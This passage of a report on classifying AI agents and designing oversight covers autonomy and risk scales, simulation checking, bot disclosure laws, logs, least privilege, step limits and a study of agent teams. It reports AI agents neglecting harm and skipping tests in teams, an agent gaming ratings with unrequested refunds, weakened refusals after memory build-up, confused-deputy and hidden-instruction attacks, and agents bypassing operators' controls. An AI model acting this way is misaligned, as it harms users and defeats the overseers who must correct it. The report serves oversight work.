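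### Rating effect and autonomy separately

Singapore's IMDA *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes an agent's action-space (what its tools and permissions allow it to do) from its autonomy (how much it decides for itself how to reach a goal). An agent with only sandboxed tools can't affect any other system, and one that can only read a database can do less damage than one that can change it. IMDA also considers whether actions can be reversed.

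Potential harm and autonomy are easy to mix up, even when they are scored separately. *Recursive Governance* (2026), a proposal for financial firms, scores the greatest harm an agent could do from 1 to 10 and its autonomy from 1 to 5. But its example of a 10 for harm is an agent that can write directly to a trading system "with no human-in-the-loop confirmation", so a lack of supervision raises both scores.

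The best data on how the two relate come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Anthropic had Claude rate 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) for risk and for autonomy, each from 1 to 10, and averaged the scores for similar actions:

| Action | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Routine checks that a system is working | 1.1 | 8.0 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
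| Showing patients' medical records to users | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Moving containers of sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Planting disguised code that steals API keys | 6.0 | 8.0 |

Autonomy is a poor stand-in for risk here. The scores are Claude's estimates, though, and Anthropic couldn't tell which actions were real. It believes many of the attempts to steal data were safety tests. The 2.2 for cryptocurrency trading is also an average, so it is little help in judging the one trade that empties a wallet. Only 0.8% of all the actions appeared irreversible, but that is about 8,000 actions in the sample.

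### Autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, propose four scales designed for oversight, and one of them, efficacy, measures effect directly. Each scale runs from 0 to 5. These are the levels of the other three, slightly shortened:

| Level | Autonomy (A) | Goal complexity (GC) | Generality (G) |
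|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as its user dictates | No goal | No task |
| 1 | Does one task automatically | One goal, pursued directly | One task |
| 2 | Does a range of tasks while a person stands ready to take over | One goal that needs a more complex sequence of actions | Closely related tasks |
| 3 | Does most tasks, but needs human input for critical decisions | Splits a goal into subgoals | Several different domains |
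| 4 | Does everything alone in certain circumstances | Balances and sequences many subgoals | Most human cognitive tasks |
| 5 | Does everything without oversight | Also generates its own goals | All human cognitive tasks |

Efficacy (E) combines how much an agent can change its environment with the type of environment. An agent that can only observe gets 0. For all other agents, the score in the published matrix matches a sum of two numbers. Limited, intermediate and comprehensive impact count as 1, 2 and 3. A simulated environment adds 0, a mediated one (where people must act on the agent's output) adds 1, and a physical one adds 2. A robot with limited impact on a physical room therefore gets 1 + 2 = 3.

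Kasirzadeh and Gabriel apply the scales to four systems:

| | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The car beats Claude on efficacy although it can do far fewer kinds of things, which seems right, since it can run someone over.

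However, adding the two parts of efficacy causes a problem. An agent with complete control of a simulation would get 3 + 0 = 3, the same as Claude with tools, even if its actions could not affect anything outside the simulation. Multiplying the control score by zero for a sealed simulation would fit better. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the matrix as initial guidance and accept that its weights may need adjusting.

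### Profiles for the four kinds

The scales also work, with some strain, for this report's recurring examples. The scores below follow the published profiles where there is a close match, and the payment agent is there for comparison:

| | Scores | Communication | Learning | Lifespan | Mobility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sugarscape agent | A3, E1, GC1, G1 | With neighbours on the grid | Some, in fuller versions | At most 100 steps | Around the grid |
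| Coding agent that works every evening | A4, E3, GC4, G2 | With its user and tools | Through its notes | Months | Acts at a distance |
| The same agent with three copies | A4, E3, GC4, G2 | Also among the four agents | Through shared notes | Minutes for the copies, months for the notes | Acts at a distance |
| Scripted earthquake bot | A1 or A5, E2, GC1, G1 | With 50,000 followers | None | Years | None |
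| One-payment agent | A1 or A5, E3 or E4, GC1, G1 | One instruction | None | Seconds | Acts at a distance |

Two entries have two values each because the scales don't quite fit. For a program with only one task, "one task automatically" and "everything without oversight" describe the same behaviour. A bank transfer also has no obvious place in the matrix, since it doesn't need a person to act on it and doesn't move a physical object.

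Efficacy singles out the payment agent, which the four properties miss, but only if an overseer reads the efficacy score on its own. The payment agent is rated A1 for autonomy and E4 for efficacy, and its scores add up to 7, the same total as AlphaGo's. This is a good reason not to add the scores, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't suggest doing so.

The scales also miss some risks. The coding agent gets the same scores with or without its copies because all four agents have the same permissions, but the copies make it possible for a mistake to pass from one agent to another. The earthquake bot's scores may also stay the same when its operator sells the account to someone who promotes a cryptocurrency. An overseer who uses the communication and lifespan columns at least has a reason to ask who reads the account and whether the same person still runs it.

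Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, proposes a different set of scales, along with an entry test. To count as an agent, a system must:

- have a measurable and lasting effect on its environment
- pursue goals through several planned steps
- keep track of the state of its environment from one interaction to the next

Bent then rates each agent as threshold, intermediate or advanced on five scales: environmental interaction, goal-directed behaviour, temporal coherence (how well it keeps its state and memory over time), learning and adaptation, and autonomy.

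This would make research papers easier to compare, which is Bent's main purpose, but it would be a risky basis for safety rules. The payment agent doesn't plan a series of steps or keep a record, so it would probably fail the entry test and not be covered by any rule that applied only to "agents". The scales also measure sophistication more than effect on the outside world. Bent rates the residents of Smallville, a simulated town run by language models, as intermediate to advanced at interacting with their environment, and a robot vacuum cleaner only as threshold, even though only the vacuum cleaner can trip somebody.

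### Does more autonomy mean more risk?

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue that the risks to people increase as they hand over more control. They distinguish five levels by how much the model controls. At the first level, the model's output doesn't affect what the program does next. At the second, it chooses between paths; at the third, it selects a tool and its inputs; and at the fourth, it determines which steps to take and when to stop. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code.

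They go through fourteen values, such as privacy, safety and efficiency. For nine of them, they find that more autonomy only adds risk. For the other five, it can also bring benefits, such as saving users' time. They see no clear benefit in full autonomy and prefer systems that leave people some control.

Their best argument is that each decision handed over removes a chance to catch a mistake. In 1980, American warning computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on their way, and bomber crews rushed to their stations before people checked other warning systems and found the alarm was false. Developers of AI agents worry about more everyday mistakes. In *The Perils of Agency* (2026), 19 of 35 participants said agents make inaccuracy worse because errors compound when an agent takes many steps alone.

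A small calculation shows how autonomy and effect work together. Suppose an agent gets one payment in 1,000 wrong, and a human reviewer catches nine out of ten wrong payments:

| | Expected loss per payment |
|---|---|
| $450,000 payments, no review | 0.001 × $450,000 = $450 |
| $450,000 payments, with review | 0.001 × 0.1 × $450,000 = $45 |
| $300 payments, no review | 0.001 × $300 = $0.30 |

For a given size of payment, removing the reviewer makes the loss ten times as large, so Mitchell and colleagues are right about any one system whose access stays the same. But their claim doesn't hold when comparing different systems, because the agent with $300 payments is far safer than the reviewed one despite having more autonomy.

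They warn that an agent connected to a bank account could drain it. That danger comes from the connection, because even a model on the third of their five levels, which only picks a tool and its inputs, could do it with one call. A coding agent that writes and runs programs inside a sealed test environment seems fully autonomous under the short description of their top level, but it can do very little harm. Their fuller definition avoids this mismatch by requiring the code to go "beyond predefined constraints", which makes the constraints at least as important as the autonomy.

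### Can anyone score an agent on its own?

Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents without Agency*, reject the idea behind all these scales, that a program can contain more or less agency. Drawing on sociology and anthropology, they argue that agency is something people attribute to each other and to machines. People who treat something as an agent also hold it accountable, by praising or blaming it, asking for its reasons and expecting it to meet obligations. Timaite and Castelle criticise Kasirzadeh and Gabriel for adopting AI researchers' definitions uncritically, and Mitchell and colleagues for assuming that a system could attain "full autonomy" as a property.

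They compare a person walking, a person driving, and a person behind the wheel of a self-driving car that a company designed. The person may be the same in all three cases, but who is responsible for an accident changes, and measuring the person or the car alone would not reveal that.

Pash's agent is an even better example. When strangers sent it 52 million tokens, the most it could lose rose from about $50,000 to about $500,000, although its model and program hadn't changed. The loss also required a person who handed over the wallet, a fault that crashed the session, someone who begged for money with a story, and a payment system without refunds. A score for the agent would leave out most of this. It could also help the people involved avoid blame, since a company can say that its highly autonomous product acted by itself. Timaite and Castelle call this "agency washing".

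Anthropic's data support part of the objection. New users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let the agent act without their approval at each step in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users do so in more than 40%. The difference comes largely from the users, so Anthropic treats autonomy as a feature of a deployment rather than of a model.

But somebody still has to decide what a particular system may do. A bank that considers giving an agent access to its payment system has to set a limit before the first payment, and it can't use "agency is relational" to choose between $300 and $450,000. Timaite and Castelle favour licensing and cite California, which has both granted and revoked permission for self-driving cars to operate in limited domains. To issue such a licence, a regulator has to judge what a particular car does on particular roads.

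The objection is therefore a better reason to change what overseers score than to abandon scoring. Overseers should assess the agent together with its accounts, its users and the people who can add to its powers, and reassess when any of these change. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel partly anticipate this, noting that new tools or a new deployment can greatly change an agent's profile and recommending regular reassessment of each deployment. Even a good assessment doesn't settle who should be held responsible when something goes wrong, so Timaite and Castelle's point about accountability still applies.

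### How a harm spreads, lasts and changes

Once an overseer knows what an agent can affect, the four properties help show what could happen after the first mistake. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for organisations that build their own agents, uses similar information. It includes a checklist of how agentic a tool is, but the result does not count towards the final risk tier. The twelve factors it scores include whether the agent controls other agents, whether its actions feed into one another, and whether harm can build up across sessions.

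Suppose an AI agent pays a false invoice for $1,000. If it then stops for good, the loss is $1,000. If it saves the fraudster's account number in its notes and pays the same invoice every day for 30 days, the loss is $30,000. If three other agents read those notes and do the same, the total loss is $120,000.

Learning could also change the kind of harm. The agent might record that this supplier's invoices never cause problems and stop checking them, which would let the fraudster send larger ones. If the company copies the agent to a new server, the false account number goes with it, so correcting the notes on the old server won't stop the payments.

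The amount at stake in the first payment still matters most. With a limit of $10 per payment, the same month of mistakes by all four agents would cost $1,200. A Sugarscape agent has no real money at stake, so it causes no losses outside the simulation however many neighbours it trades with.

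## What oversight does each kind of agent need?

Oversight of agent-based models mostly means checking their conclusions before anyone relies on them. A simulation can't hurt anyone directly, but people act on its results. If a city closes a school because a model wrongly predicted that families would move away, children have to travel further. The other kinds of agent need limits and supervision while they run.

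### Checking a simulation

Other researchers can check a simulation only if they know exactly what it does. Early descriptions were often too incomplete for anyone to rebuild the model, according to Grimm, Railsback and colleagues (2020), in *The ODD Protocol for Describing Agent-Based and Other Simulation Models*. ODD stands for Overview, Design concepts and Details, and is a standard format that ecologists introduced in 2006. It has seven elements. For a grid version of Schelling's model, a modeller might fill them in like this:

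| Element | What it describes | Schelling's model |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Purpose and patterns | What the model is for, and the patterns used to judge it | To see whether mild preferences can separate two groups; large single-group blocks |
| 2. Entities, state variables and scales | What exists in the model and what can vary | Households with a group and a position, on a 20-by-20 grid |
| 3. Process overview and scheduling | Who does what, and in what order | Households take turns in random order, and each move takes effect before the next household counts its neighbours |
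| 4. Design concepts | Eleven concepts, including what emerges and what the modeller imposes | The blocks emerge; the modeller imposes the threshold |
| 5. Initialization | The starting state | 320 households in random cells |
| 6. Input data | Outside data that the model reads | None |
| 7. Submodels | Every process in full detail | A household with less than 70% similar neighbours moves to the nearest empty cell that satisfies it |

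The third element would have prevented the confusion over when a Sugarscape agent uses up its sugar. But Grimm and colleagues find that many modellers describe the model they have in mind, and advise them to describe "what the program does" instead. A typical description takes five to ten pages, so it often ends up in a supplement that reviewers read less carefully.

If the agents run on a language model, the seventh element can't be complete, because nobody can read the model's rule from its weights. The modeller can still record the exact model version, prompts, settings and every output. Others could then replay the run even after the developer withdraws the model.

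A good description shows what the modeller built, but the conclusion may still depend on one doubtful assumption. In a sensitivity test, the modeller changes an assumption and checks whether the conclusion still holds. The modeller needs to choose the test values carefully. In Schelling's model, a household with eight neighbours needs six similar ones at any threshold from 0.65 to 0.75, because 6/8 = 0.75, but needs seven at 0.76. A modeller who tried only 0.65, 0.70 and 0.75 would see no change in this household's behaviour and could wrongly conclude that the threshold hardly matters.

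The last check is to compare the simulation's results with data. Modellers often calibrate a simulation first, which means adjusting its numbers until the results match what happened. A match with the same data proves little, so they need to keep some data back for the comparison, perhaps from a later year or another city. Grimm (2020), in *Describing simulation experiments*, recommends that modellers report calibration, experiments and analysis in one section, which helps readers see whether they kept data back.

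All this can take weeks, especially if a second team rebuilds the model from its description. That is too much work for a classroom exercise, but worthwhile when a mistake in the model could lead to closing the wrong school.

### Disclosure and detection of social bots

People who read a social bot's posts can't inspect its program, so lawmakers have started by requiring operators to disclose that it is a bot. California's Bolstering Online Transparency Act, in force since July 2019, forbids using a bot to mislead people in California about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into buying something or to influence their vote. An operator who clearly discloses the bot complies. The law defines a bot as an account whose posts or actions are all, or substantially all, not made by a person, so it may not cover an account that a person runs half the time.

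The EU's rules apply whether or not anyone intends to deceive. Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain it. According to the legal briefing *Is It A Bot?* (Mondaq, 2026), the article's first duty covers bots on social networks as well as AI agents that phone or email people on their own. Providers must make sure people know they are dealing with AI and, if an agent acts for someone else, who that is. They can omit this information only if it would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person.

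Article 50 also requires providers to put machine-readable marks in the text, images, audio and video that their systems generate. Providers of systems on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to Seyfarth's *EU AI Act Transparency Enforcement Starts This Sunday!* (2026). Organisations that publish AI-generated text on matters of public interest must label it, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

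For bots with an audience in both places, the two laws would probably work out like this:

| Bot | California's law | The AI Act's duty to disclose an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model bot that hides what it is and argues with voters about an election | Applies | Applies |
| Language-model bot that does the same about vaccines | Doesn't apply, unless it is selling something or seeking votes | Applies |
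| Script that only reposts a politician | Applies if the operator means to deceive voters | Doesn't apply, because there is no two-way exchange |
| Script that posts earthquake warnings | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |

People who run covert campaigns won't label their accounts voluntarily, so somebody else has to find those accounts. Detection software isn't accurate enough to do this alone. At the error rates BotBuster had in the test described earlier, a platform with a million accounts would remove 130,000 bots and 133,000 people if it suspended every flagged account, and it would miss 123,000 bots.

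It is safer for a platform to use the software to choose which accounts to examine than to suspend accounts automatically. The platform might ask the owner of a flagged account to pass a check or add a label, and suspend the account only if the owner does not, or if other evidence, such as login records, connects it to a campaign. People suspended by mistake also need a way to appeal, which the EU's Digital Services Act requires of all but the smallest platforms. Examining accounts first costs more, and a campaign can do a lot in the meantime.

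### Safeguards for AI agents

AI agents need more oversight than a label because they can change other people's files and spend their money. Communication, learning, lifespan and mobility each call for a different safeguard.

An agent that communicates needs a log of the messages it sends and the content it reads, because an attacker can hide instructions in a web page or an email. The log is of little use after an incident if the agent could have edited it. One remedy is to store the log elsewhere and end each entry with a hash of the entry before it, so that changing an entry makes the later hashes wrong. NIST, the US standards institute, has made a tamper-evident record one of ten principles for agents in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth and colleagues, 2026).

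Logs can compromise privacy, because a support agent's log contains customers' addresses and complaints. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), by Alan Chan and colleagues, assesses logging, real-time monitoring and identifiers for agents, and discusses the danger of concentrating power. A company that kept the logs for most of the world's agents would have a great deal of information about other people and companies.

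An agent that learns needs new tests after its memory or model changes. One coding agent described earlier refused far fewer harmful requests after gathering experience, even though its weights hadn't changed, so its earlier test results would have been misleading. An owner can't repeat every test each time the agent saves a note, but could repeat them after changing the model or adding a tool, and on a regular schedule in between.

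A small number of tests can miss rare failures. If an agent mishandles 1% of a certain kind of request, it has a 37% chance of passing all of 100 tests on such requests (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). With 300 tests, the chance falls to about 5%, but the testing takes three times as much work.

The owner should also keep dated copies of the memory, so that an earlier one can be restored when a test fails. Restoring a copy doesn't reverse what the agent has done since the copy was made. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes "rollbacks" for this, which are tools that void or undo an agent's actions. These could work for a booking or an edited file, but a cryptocurrency transfer may be impossible to reverse.

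An agent that runs for months needs a named owner and an expiry date. If the employee who set up a coding agent leaves, the company has to appoint a new owner or let the agent stop.

An AI agent usually acts on other systems without moving to them, so overseeing its mobility means limiting its permissions. Ideally, it has only the permissions its task needs, a principle called least privilege. This principle is hard to apply to an agent that chooses its own steps. NIST's concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (February 2026) asks how to apply it when nobody can fully predict which actions the agent will need to take.

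The agent also needs an identity that other systems can verify. If it logs in with its owner's password, the records can't show which of them deleted a file. @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿* (2026), an article in the Japanese technology press, reports that NIST warned against this practice in August. NIST recommended giving short-lived agents credentials that expire as quickly as the agents do.

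Verifying an agent's identity doesn't make it trustworthy. In a "confused deputy" attack, someone who lacks permission to do something tricks an agent that has permission into doing it for them. The agent's credentials are genuine, so a bank or database accepts the request.

Human approval could catch some of these attacks, but NIST also noted in August that people who receive too many requests start to approve them without reading. At 20 seconds per request, an agent that asks 300 times a day would take up 100 minutes of somebody's time, and few people would stay attentive. NIST mentions a "flight plan" as an alternative, in which a person approves a range of actions beforehand and the system stops the agent if it goes outside that range. The person can then focus on exceptions, such as a refund far above the usual amount.

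### Zittrain's limit on steps

In a 2024 article for *The Atlantic*, "We Need to Control AI Agents Now", Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain proposed a limit on how long AI agents can run. He explained the proposal on a podcast, *Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents* (Zittrain, Frazier and Patja, 2024). The idea comes from internet routing. Every packet of data carries a number called its "time to live". Each router that forwards the packet lowers the number by one, and the packet is discarded when the number reaches zero, so a misdirected packet can't circulate forever. Zittrain wants agents to have a similar limit on the number of steps they can take. An agent that reached its limit would pause until a person restarted it.

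He was thinking of agents whose owners have forgotten them or disappeared. Someone could pay for ten years of computing in advance and leave an agent harassing a person online long after its owner's grudge had passed.

Zittrain also described an accident in which two much simpler programs set the prices of a used book on Amazon. One seemed to charge 1% less than its rival, and the other about 30% more. Each round therefore multiplied the price by about 0.99 × 1.3 = 1.287, and one copy reached about $2.4 million. A book that started at $20 would reach that price in 47 rounds. If the programs had needed a person's permission to continue after ten rounds, its price would have stopped at about $250.

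An agent and its copies need to share one step limit. Otherwise, an agent allowed 1,000 steps can get 4,000 by starting three copies. The agent also needs an end date, because at ten steps a month it would take more than eight years to use up 1,000.

Programs that run agents often have a limit on steps or cost, but the owner can raise it and outsiders can't see it. Zittrain wanted the allowance to be visible so that a website could treat an agent with a million steps left as suspicious. Under NIST's October 2026 principles, as summarised in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026), an agent's access should be temporary and revocable, and the agent should be traceable to whoever launched it. A forgotten agent would then lose its access even if its program kept running, but the principles don't give other services a count of its steps.

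Zittrain also proposed labelling agents with something like a licence plate, which lets the authorities find a car's owner without showing the name to everyone on the road. The AI Act goes further by requiring disclosure of whom an agent acts for, but only when the agent deals with people. To encourage owners to use the labels, Zittrain suggested capping their liability. Victims of a very large mistake might then not recover all their losses, so the cap would be worthwhile only if the labels prevented a good deal of harm.

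### Why teams acted less safely than single agents

An agentic AI system needs the same safeguards as each of its agents, but these may not be enough. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same jobs to single agents and to teams built on the same Claude model, and the teams' choices were usually less safe.

In one job, agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000.

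No program could both catch 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient within $1,000. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27 people. The average cost would then be at least (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445. To stay within $1,000, the program could treat at most 14 people, which would miss half the cases even if everyone it treated had sepsis. The agents therefore had to decide which goal mattered more.

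In the ordinary team, a manager split the program into eight parts and assigned one to each of eight coders, who couldn't contact one another. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's program missed about 17 more of the 28 sepsis patients than the single agent's did, a gap of 59 percentage points. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

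A second job reversed part of this pattern. The agents wrote a program to recommend 50 of 90 news articles, with goals of at most 5% misinformation and at least 5 million views. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap this time, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. Results from a single agent, or from a team on another job, do not reliably predict how a team will behave.

Neither goal in the news job was achievable, even on its own. The 50 most popular articles had only about 4.3 million views. Half of the 90 articles were misinformation, so any list of 50 had to include at least five of them (10%). The comparison between teams and single agents is still valid because both faced the same limits.

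Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists have studied in bystanders who each leave it to someone else to help. Agents in the teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, which would have shown that it missed patients. When they found harm, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to another agent. A coding agent that keeps to its own part is following instructions, but this may leave nobody responsible for the work as a whole.

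To test this explanation, the researchers compared how much better other arrangements did than the ordinary team on the sepsis job. They then repeated the comparison after accounting for whether any agent had tested the whole program, found harm and tried to fix it. If these behaviours explained the difference, it should shrink:

| Arrangement | Advantage over the ordinary team, in points | Advantage left after accounting for the three behaviours |
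|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The three behaviours account for 84% of the single agent's advantage, which is good support for the explanation. But another Claude model identified the behaviours from the agents' transcripts, and it had access to each run's outcome. Although it had to quote evidence, it may have searched more thoroughly for neglect in the runs that went badly. In the news job, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

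The safety lead was a coder who was responsible for the safety of the whole program and could change any file. The safety document stated the safety requirements, and the manager wrote it before dividing up the work. It seems to have made agents' decisions more cautious, though it didn't make them test more. Using both worked most reliably. On the sepsis job, this brought teams back to the level of single agents. On the news job, it brought them within a few points of single agents for every model except Opus 4.6, which was still 8 points behind.

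Several obvious remedies didn't work reliably. Having agents review each other's work did little, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coder to take responsibility for the whole, or to report concerns to the manager, also failed to close the gap in the sepsis job. A lead with authority differs from both because one agent is explicitly responsible for the job and can make the repair.

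The researchers also tested teams of AI consultants that wrote proposals for clients, some of whom wanted help with things like evading sanctions. With Opus 4.1, an independent ethics lead raised the team's ethics score above the single agent's, and adding a safety document raised it further. Most of the other models started with a smaller gap between the team's score and the single agent's.

The study tested only Claude models, and newer ones have since come out. The gap didn't shrink consistently as models became more capable, so an operator shouldn't assume that a newer model has solved the problem. The study also treats the single agent's choice as the right one. This is reasonable when the alternative is missed sepsis, but a hospital would probably want to be told that its two goals conflict and to make the choice itself.

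### Official guidance on agents in 2026

Singapore launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026 and updated it in May. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists its four parts: assess and limit risks beforehand, make people meaningfully accountable, put technical controls in place, and help users act responsibly. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. The framework defines agentic AI as AI agents that can plan and act independently for users, so it covers both single agents and teams of agents.

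The EU's transparency rules depend on what a system does to people. Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026) notes that the final guidelines include wording specifically about AI agents. But a support agent and a social bot that chats with people have the same basic duty to disclose that they are AI. Article 50 doesn't cover some messages between machines that no person sees, so most of what the agents in a team write to each other could be outside the rules.

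NIST comes closest to treating the kinds of agent separately. Its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* describes plans for one set of security controls for single agents and another for multi-agent systems. (A presidential order of September 2026 directed federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".) In October, NIST was still developing these controls and had outlined only those for AI that makes predictions.

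NIST and two US security agencies have also issued ten voluntary practices for incidents in which agents bypass their operators' controls during training or testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. One practice is to confirm that an agent is contained before it resumes work.

None of this guidance is designed for agent-based models. That seems sensible, since simulated agents can't deceive customers or misuse accounts, and scientific standards such as ODD suit them better.

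### A shop that keeps adding to its agent

Suppose a shop uses an AI agent to answer customers' questions on its website. The agent can look up orders and refund up to $50 on each. It keeps nothing after a conversation ends. The shop then gives it persistent memory, later adds other agents, and finally connects them to a social media account:

| Step | What could newly go wrong | What the shop adds |
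|---|---|---|
| Single support agent | A customer thinks it is a person, or tricks it into paying a refund | A notice that it is AI, a message log, its own login, the $50 limit, a named owner and an expiry date |
| Persistent memory | The agent learns a bad habit or keeps private details | Repeated tests, dated copies of the memory, and a date for deleting each note |
| A team with separate agents for orders, stock and refunds | Each agent assumes that another has checked the request | Logs of messages between agents, a safety lead, a safety document, a shared refund limit and one switch that stops them all |
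| Social media account | Strangers can reach the team, and many people see each mistake | A label on the account, approval for unusual posts, and no access to refunds from the account |

EU law requires the notice at the first step. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency* (2026) suggests the wording "You are interacting with an AI system" at the start of the conversation. The provider is responsible for the notice, and the shop can be the provider if it had the agent built and runs it under its own name.

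After the second step, the agent might learn to offer unrequested refunds to get good ratings, as in the case described earlier. Tests run before it had a memory wouldn't reveal this. The shop could run the same 300 made-up conversations every month and look for a rise in refunds.

When the shop adds the team, it should keep the refund limit but have the payment system apply it to each order rather than to each agent. Otherwise, if three agents can each refund $50 on the same order, a customer who asks all three could receive $150. The safety lead could be the refund agent or a separate agent, but it must be able to stop a payment that another agent has started.

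A small mistake is much more expensive on the social media account. If the account publicly gives one person an undeserved $50 refund, and 1% of its 20,000 followers ask for the same, the shop could lose $10,000. If the account can't give refunds, customers who complain there have to go to the website, which will annoy some of them. For a small shop, withholding a permission like this is still much cheaper than building a system to monitor its use.

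### Should the rules follow uses instead?

One objection is that the law shouldn't distinguish between kinds of agent. An agent that recommends films and one that decides who gets a loan can have the same design, but only the second can stop someone from buying a home. The EU's AI Act mostly regulates by use, with its strictest duties for systems in areas such as hiring, credit and education. Rules for kinds of agent would also be easy to avoid. If teams of agents needed a licence, a company could call its team a single agent with several parts, and regulators don't agree on what separates the two.

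This is a strong argument about how strict the rules should be, because a hospital's sepsis program needs more testing than a film recommender, whatever kind of agent wrote it.

But an agent's use doesn't determine which safeguards will work. In the sepsis experiment, the single agent and the team had the same use, model and goals, yet their results differed by up to 59 points, and appointing a safety lead makes sense only for the team. A rule based only on use would treat the two alike. Similarly, a bank needs to know whether its loan agent has a memory before deciding when to retest it.

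Regulators could base the standard of oversight on what an agent is used for, and base the safeguards needed to meet it on the agent's properties. For the shop's system, they would only need to ask whether its agents exchange messages, what they remember, when they stop and which systems they can reach, without settling whether it counts as agentic AI. The shop would have to answer these questions again whenever it added something to the system. That is more work than choosing a label once, but each of the shop's three additions created a risk that the previous safeguards didn't cover.
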